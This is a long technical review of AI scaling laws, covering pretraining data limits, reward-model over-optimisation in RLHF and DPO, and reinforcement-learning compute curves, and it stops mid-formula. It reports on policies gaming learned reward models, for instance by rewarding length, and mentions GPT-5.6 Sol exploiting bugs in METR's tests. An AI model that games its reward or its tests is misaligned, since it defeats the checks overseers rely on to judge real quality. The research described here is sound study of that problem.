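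A small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase how often a model finishes a long task. If a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks. At 90% it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. The first two improvements each halve the error rate per step, but the first raises the number of finished tasks tenfold and the second triples it. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

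With the 2022 constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The difference is less than 3% of Gopher's total loss but 19% of its loss above the floor. Chinchilla also scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU. The two models differed in a few other training details, so the extra data may not explain the whole gain.

The forum essay *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises a similar possibility about the compute that models use to answer questions. A $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that no number of $100 queries could. Its writer isn't sure whether this is true.

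Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, objects to treating the compute in a scaling law as a cost in itself. That compute is an abstract amount of work, which Lu calls logical compute, and the real resources it requires depend on the efficiency of hardware and software. If that efficiency keeps rising, a steep exponent is less of an obstacle. Ord would presumably answer that each efficiency gain only shifts the curve. But a shift that recurs every year greatly affects the pace of progress, so much of their disagreement is about how long the gains will continue.

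### When there is too little new text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees nearly all its training text only once. If developers run short of new text, they can only increase model size. Spending a hundred times Chinchilla's compute on a larger model, with the same 1.4 trillion tokens, would lower the loss to about 1.87, compared with 1.81 if model and data grew together. Enlarging only the model would remove 27% of the loss above the floor set by language itself, instead of half. No model of any size could get below 1.85 with the same text, so a shortage of text would make the loss level off well above that floor.

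Developers can train on the same text several times. Chinchilla was trained on its Wikipedia articles more than three times over. Early scaling laws for repetition assumed that each pass is worth a constant fraction δ of the one before, so n tokens can never be worth more than n/(1 - δ) fresh ones, however often they are repeated. If δ were 0.9, four passes would be worth 3.4 times the text, and endless passes 10 times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also models the value of repeated tokens as decaying exponentially, with the first few repeats nearly as good as new text.

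Further repetition can do harm. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss began to rise after the same data was repeated too many times, whereas the earlier laws predicted that it would level off. The likely reason is that the model starts to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, argue that the additive Chinchilla formula has the wrong form for repeated data, because the value of another pass depends on the size of the model. Their formula lets repetition and model size interact, and it fits experiments with repeated data much better. They also tested randomly masking parts of the training text to limit memorisation, and estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. The gain is useful but modest. If compute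 grows fourfold a year under balanced scaling, the need for data doubles every year, so a one-off factor of 1.3 covers between four and five months of growth.

Synthetic text, which AI models write, is another possible substitute. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models on synthetic textbooks or rephrased web pages. It also describes attempts to fill gaps in one language with good text in another, which only partly worked. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining.

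Better selection of text looks more promising. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, so a developer with cleaner text may need less of it. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Training after pretraining explains part of that result, so the comparison can't show how much the data contributed.

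### Reports of a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Ge and colleagues' fitted inflection point for base models also falls in November 2024, the month of the first reports.

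OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. It did worse at competition mathematics than the company's smaller reasoning models. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as OpenAI shifted its effort towards reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

A new model can disappoint even if the scaling law holds. With the 2022 constants, the roughly 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would cut the reducible loss by about 48%, while a tenfold increase would cut it by only 30%. A successor with ten times GPT-4's compute should therefore feel like a smaller step. Outsiders would need the model's loss and training compute to tell whether the law had broken, and OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether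 the law holds, because the company apparently expected to gain more by spending the next dollar on later training than on pretraining.

Stanford HAI finds that training compute has continued to rise. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but the leading developers no longer disclose theirs, so that figure is weak evidence of the size of the largest models of 2026. Pretraining's contribution to those models is also hard to isolate, because their developers expanded the later stages of training at the same time.

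The claim that scaling is nearing a limit reappeared in November 2026, in the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which a panel of 12 experts writes every five years. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel believes that scaling drove the main advances since 2021, but that new high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

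On this account, the obstacle is the supply and price of the inputs, and each multiplication of compute could still bring the same returns as before. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", since it finds no effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. If that continues, it weakens the economic case that Ord describes, in which each generation of models earns enough to pay for training the next.

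## Reward models: when optimising a learned score stops helping

Developers who move spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning need a score for every answer the model writes. No program can compute one for an essay or a piece of advice, so for these they use a reward model trained on human feedback, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A bigger pretraining run always improves the loss at least a little, but training harder against a reward model makes the answers worse past a certain point.

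### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which would give probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number r for a whole answer. They then train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about such choices, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

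P = σ(r(A) - r(B))

where σ is the logistic function from item-response theory. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of -ln P for the choices people actually made. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary.

A penalty based on the KL divergence keeps the policy model close to its starting point. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become, averaged over the new policy's answers. At a KL divergence of 6, a typical answer is about 400 times as likely as it was before training.

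### Why training finds the errors

If a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error, choosing the highest-scoring of many answers selects for both quality and lucky errors. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of the gain in score that reflects better quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the total variance. For example, if the error variance is one third of the quality variance, 75% of the gain is real. Under these assumptions, choosing from more answers never lowers the average quality of the chosen answer.

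Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as training proceeds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, it may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes answers longer than any in those comparisons. At that point extra length no longer helps, and the policy gets higher scores for worse answers. This can happen without the policy having any information about the flaw, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well.

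### A model in place of the human judges

To measure the fall, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers throughout training, and asking people each time would cost too much. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its preferences as correct. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

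They did this in two ways. For best-of-n sampling, they generated n answers with the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score, which left the policy's weights unchanged. The KL divergence for this method is ln n - (n - 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. They also used reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs.

One of the test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidate answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to -0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the gold score for this one recovered with 30,000 candidates. But averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell under both methods,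 while the proxy score kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in gold score over the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α - βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α - β·ln d)

The constant α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain; their values differ between methods. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a better test than most of the curves fitted to METR's horizons. Gao and colleagues chose it from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

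### Where the peaks are

R peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α - 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the maximum gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α - β - β·ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β - 1) and the maximum gain is β times that distance.

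The paper shows α and β only in charts, so this example uses invented values. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which requires sampling about 1,400 answers.

| Answers per question | KL divergence | Gain in true score | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | +0.27 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | +0.07 |
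| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 | -0.03 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | -0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 | -0.15 |

The first ten answers provide 72% of the maximum gain from this reward model. Returns to scaling shrink quickly and then turn negative.

For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and falls to zero at d = 12.2. Lowering β by an eighth, to 0.35, would double the KL divergence at the peak and raise the maximum gain by 25%, so modest improvements in a reward model's robustness can matter a lot.

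Optimising past the peak makes quality fall, which is worse than a plateau, where further spending only wastes money. A developer who stops at the peak avoids this decline, but the reward model still limits the quality they can reach. Finding the peak requires an independent measure of quality, because the training score keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the peak was higher and came later. In the best-of-n runs, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was nearly the same for all sizes and β fell as the reward model grew.

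Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes through the same ones gave 0.684, but one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data as simple as the one for size.

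Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ s·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about s·√(2·ln m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so a developer can't use them to choose better than the best of 2M. The smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM) therefore limits the improvement in true quality. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can use only a fixed additional amount of KL divergence.

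To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could reach. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) fitted about as well (R² = 0.992) as one in ln M (0.990). For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better. Lines in M or √M fitted far worse. The pattern was nearly the same when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

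On the fitted curve, increasing the data from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add about 77% as much as the earlier 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000. Returns to each multiplication of the data would therefore shrink slowly. The curve has no threshold near 2,000 comparisons, perhaps because these proxies started from much better language models than Gao's did. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning, and left actual policy training and human labels to future work.

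Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same throughout, Gao's formula becomes

R = d(α - β·ln d + β·ln k)

At a fixed total distance, each extra round adds less than the last, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the gains from retraining as diminishing. But if the total distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, k, so that every round stops at its own peak, the formula gives a maximum gain proportional to k, with no ceiling. This result requires α and β to stay constant, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. Each round also needs new human labels, and the answers may get harder to judge.

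In Gao's runs, the widely used KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but not a higher gold score. Its effect therefore resembled stopping training early. The researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Its loss function treats the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as its reward. There is no separate score to exploit, so one might expect the hump to disappear.

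Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that too much optimisation also makes models worse under methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, at seven settings of the constraint on KL divergence, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Under loose constraints, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

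Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula, so the evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for its exact formula.

The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised much less. With one related method, the largest model hardly over-optimised at all. In DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and this result can't show what happens when only the policy grows.

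### Accurate judges can be poor teachers

Developers usually pick reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that a model ranks correctly. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives 0.501 to good answers and 0.500 to bad ones ranks every pair correctly, yet provides almost no signal to learn from.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound depends on the variance of the scores across the answers the current policy is likely to give. It is proportional to that variance to the power -1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles it.

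In one experiment, a reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with this reward model than with others that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. In the first few passes through the data, training with some of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training with the true reward. Their advantage faded with longer training, as true quality levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. A combination of reward variance and accuracy predicted early progress best, with a correlation of 0.94, but this figure comes from a handful of reward functions, one of which was built to be accurate but uninformative.

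Accuracy is also a poor guide for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such models on creative writing. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels to train reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some that reasoned first and some that answered directly. They then used these reward models to train policies with a version of DPO that generates new answers throughout training.

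Reasoning judges were more accurate than direct-answer judges on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but policies trained with them usually did worse. Policies trained with direct-answer judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings, with an average advantage of 126 Elo points across all eight. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak. In a separate test, a reasoning judge saved partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, worked better for training policies than a later version at 82.3%.

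Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model also answered directly, and may have shared quirks with the direct judges. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, the direct judges' policies won 42, or about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a winning policy opened with the same line, so a policy can get a high gold score with writing that most readers would find repetitive.

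### Larger policies, larger judges

A larger policy may not exploit its reward model's errors any sooner than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

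Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested a wider range on problems with known answers. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Part of the drop may come from the tests, since a stronger policy has fewer easy points left to gain. Razin's theorem suggests another possible reason. Training slows if a fixed reward model gives similar scores to most of a strong policy's answers.

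Using more compute in other ways also soon stopped helping much. The 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7% on five tests before reinforcement learning. Training with four answers per question raised this to 52.3% with a 9-billion reward model and 53.5% with a 32-billion one. Going from four answers to sixteen added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger. Over more than 200,000 training questions, the reward rose steadily, while most test scores jumped early and then hardly moved.

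The four experiments disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Measure of true quality | Larger reward model | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Learned gold model | Higher, later peak | Smaller gain, peak in the same place |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4's verdicts | Same model as the policy | Less over-optimisation |
| Hou and colleagues | Mostly tests with known answers | Modest gain in reasoning | Smaller gain |
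| Raychev and colleagues | Learned gold model | Higher peak, less regularly with reasoning judges | Higher peak, but an earlier one with reasoning judges |

Hou's plateau is compatible with Gao's finding that scores rise and then fall. Hou and colleagues kept a KL penalty, trained the reward model partly on whether answers were correct, and tested mostly on tasks where a longer or more flattering answer earns nothing, all of which would delay a fall. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, scores did drop significantly when they used 16 answers per question.

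Raychev's results come closest to showing a policy outgrow its judge. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the smallest policies were still improving near the end of training, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. With a direct judge of the same size, larger policies did better. Judges larger than the policy still helped in that study, so developers who scale up a policy probably also need to scale up its reward model and spend more compute for the same relative gain.

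### When the standard is human taste

Most of these experiments use a fixed model as the source of truth. That model is consistent, so a larger proxy with more data can keep getting closer to it. People disagree with one another, so it is less clear that their judgements give a proxy a single target to approach.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power law with more data at every model size. On tests with objectively correct answers, the larger models improved on more benchmarks than the smaller ones. On tests of subjective preference, neither data nor model size produced a trend.

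Some of that flat result comes from the tests themselves. Style affected the reward models' scores less as training went on, while some of the human and AI judges behind the subjective tests favoured longer or richer answers. A reward model could therefore get better at judging substance without scoring higher on those tests. Adding one of the pretrained reward models to the team's own RLHF process still raised in-house evaluation scores by 4–8%.

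Hou's experiments support the same conclusion. The larger reward model helped with mathematics and code, but the smaller one did better on AlignBench, possibly because the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences. Giving the policy more new training data does not always help either. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance, which suggests that good prompts are scarce.

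Raychev and colleagues found large gains from bigger judges in creative writing, where quality is a matter of taste. But they measured those gains with a gold model trained on votes, and they trained the judges on that model's labels. Their result shows that judges can get better at imitating one learned standard, which is compatible with the flat curve in *WorldPM*.

### Checks and rubrics

A verifiable reward removes the learned score and the errors in it that training exploits. When a program compares a final answer with the known one, the policy can't gain by writing more or sounding more confident. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in its 2025 paper on the R1 models that it trained R1-Zero without a learned reward model because such models are prone to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning and take extra resources to retrain. An automatic check needs no retraining as the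 policy improves, so a developer can train against it for far longer.

Models can also over-optimise a score that was not learned, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it exploited bugs in METR's tests. A programmer can usually find and repair a faulty test, but a reward model's faults are harder to fix because they are spread over billions of weights.

Rubrics extend part of this approach to tasks that no program can mark. A rubric lists specific criteria for one task, such as whether a summary of a drug trial reports the number of patients and the main side effects, and a language model checks the answer against each item. Because the questions are narrow, the judge's general bias towards certain styles has less effect on the score. But the judge is still a learned model, and a policy can satisfy every item with an answer that an expert would reject, so a rubric probably moves the peak but does not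 remove it.

Training models on fiction, humour, tone and personal advice still depends on learned scores, because people disagree about what is good and often can't write down their criteria. The same is true of much professional work whose quality becomes clear only months later, such as choosing a research question or designing an organisation's strategy.

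## Policy models: what more reinforcement learning buys

Even when an automatic check replaces the learned reward model, the gains from reinforcement learning level off. In the largest public set of experiments, success rates follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with a ceiling that depends on the model and how it is trained.

### One training step

Those experiments come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for them (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers.

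In the standard set-up, each step starts with 48 problems. The policy model writes 16 answers to each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before the solution. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives +1 if they match and -1 if they don't. The algorithm then subtracts the average score for that problem from each score to get the answer's advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is -0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one -0.5. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

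If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will get at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems that the model already solves some of the time.

The method also uses a lot of compute for little information. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generated answers and only 16 updated the weights. An answer thousands of tokens long is marked only as right or wrong, whereas pretraining provides a correct next token at every position. Ord estimates that the method yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

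### A sigmoid in compute

Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of successful attempts, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted this curve to the results:

R = R0 + (A - R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The formula is the logistic curve from earlier sections with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

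When B = 1, the model has made half its total gain at Cmid, 91% at ten times Cmid and 99% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase in compute beyond Cmid therefore adds 41% of the total gain, and the second adds 8%. Most of the fitted curves are steeper. When B = 1.92, the value for the standard recipe, the model has made 99% of its gain at ten times Cmid. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute when B = 1, but only about ten times as much when B = 1.92.

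The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half put the ceiling at 0.645, and the second half followed the predicted curve closely. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, R = A - D/C^B, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same data from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards and at 0.74 when fitted from 5,000, while the sigmoid's estimate stayed at 0.645. The two formulas are nearly identical far above the sigmoid's midpoint, so the power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data.

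This is a better test than most curve fits in this field get, though an easier one than it sounds. By the fitted curve, the long run had made 93% of its gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second 50,000 added at most 3 percentage points to the pass rate. The shorter runs of the standard recipe had also made about 90% of their gain when the researchers began to extrapolate. The experiments therefore show that a run's last stretch is predictable. They provide less evidence about whether anyone could have found the ceiling from the steep part of the curve, where a forecaster would most want to know it.

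### What raises the ceiling

The table gives the fitted values for several versions of the final recipe, which Khatri and colleagues call ScaleRL. The last column follows from the other three.

| Version | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, batch of 768) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 8,000 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 | 9,800 |
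| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 40,000 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 36,000 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 16,000 |
| Mathematics and code together: mathematics | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 | 8,500 |
| Mathematics and code together: code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 | 12,600 |

Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences mean little. The larger model raised the ceiling most, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Longer answers and bigger batches (more answers per update) also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. After 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 97% of its gain and the run with a batch of 2,048 only 66%, so a developer who compared them early would pick the standard run, even though its ceiling is lower.

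Adding coding problems to the training set barely changed the ceiling on mathematics performance. Generating more answers per problem made no clear difference when the total batch size stayed the same.

The effect of improving the algorithm is less clear. When Khatri and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a simple baseline, some changes seemed to raise the ceiling a lot. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the weights run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the added precision reduced this mismatch. A different loss function also helped considerably. But when the researchers removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, and each removal mainly affected how quickly the model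 approached it.

Several of these improvements probably prevent the same breakdowns, so the recipe still works if any one of them is removed. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its low "ceiling" may partly reflect training that was about to fail. Once training is stable, better algorithms seem mostly to save compute, while a larger model or longer answers raise the level that training can reach.

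These pass rates are for new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on a separate competition exam also rose, but runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while their pass rate on the new problems was still rising.

### Other scaling studies

Many later researchers have used a simpler formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This formula fits the middle of a sigmoid, which is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

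Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both formulas, the straight line and the sigmoid, to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. Both fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. When the researchers nearly doubled the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. The paper also reports that Meta found straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

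Pretraining affects both the level and the slope of these curves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because they could vary both stages cheaply. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute (correlation 0.84). A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

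In the chess experiments with the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When total compute was small, starting reinforcement learning early didn't make up for a weak pretrained model.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank at the top of the range. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion one because a smaller model completes more training steps. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute. These power laws help developers choose settings, and they don't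 rule out returns that level off.

### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in one half of a test 30% of the time and each problem in the other half 1% of the time. After training, it solves those in the first half 80% of the time and never solves those in the second. Its success rate with one attempt per problem (pass@1) has risen from 15.5% to 40%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

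*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families, algorithms and tests. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. The paper concludes that every line of reasoning in the trained versions was already present in the base models. If so, pretraining sets the limit on a model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning only brings the model closer to it.

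The training step described above gives a reason to expect this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the algorithm has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, and those are the problems on which a model most needs new methods. To get past this limit, the paper proposes curriculum training, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

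Other results contradict the claim that training never widens a model's range. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a run of 16,000 GPU-hours on a small model, which reportedly found solutions that the base model could not. Cheng and colleagues mostly saw pass@1 rise and pass@1,024 fall, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data also reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024 on a set of programming problems.

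They also compared the methods that one model used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used that method. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that pass@k can rise or fall just because training changes how often the policy uses methods it already had.

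The chess results are mixed in the same way. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely, and pass@16 barely improved for the larger models.

Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability. Answers on the AIME mathematics exam, which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and others suggesting that the comparison could change if the reasoning is checked as well as the final answer.

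The evidence supports a weaker version of Yue's claim. Standard reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the base model can already do occasionally, and it often narrows the range of methods the model uses. But it can still turn a one-in-a-thousand success into a routine one. For users, that is in practice a new ability, whether or not the base model could in principle have produced the same answer.

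### Returns to compute at answering time

Developers can also improve results after training by letting the model think for longer or make more attempts. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in this inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%. The odds of success rose from 1:4 to 4:1, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly quadrupled them. Ord finds similar slopes for other models and tests, although some combinations of model and test level off below 80%.

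Repeated attempts have their own scaling law. On a single question that a model gets right 10% of the time, 44 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. A whole test improves much more slowly, because the questions left unsolved are increasingly the hardest ones. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), earlier studies found that

-ln(pass@k) = u·k^(-v)

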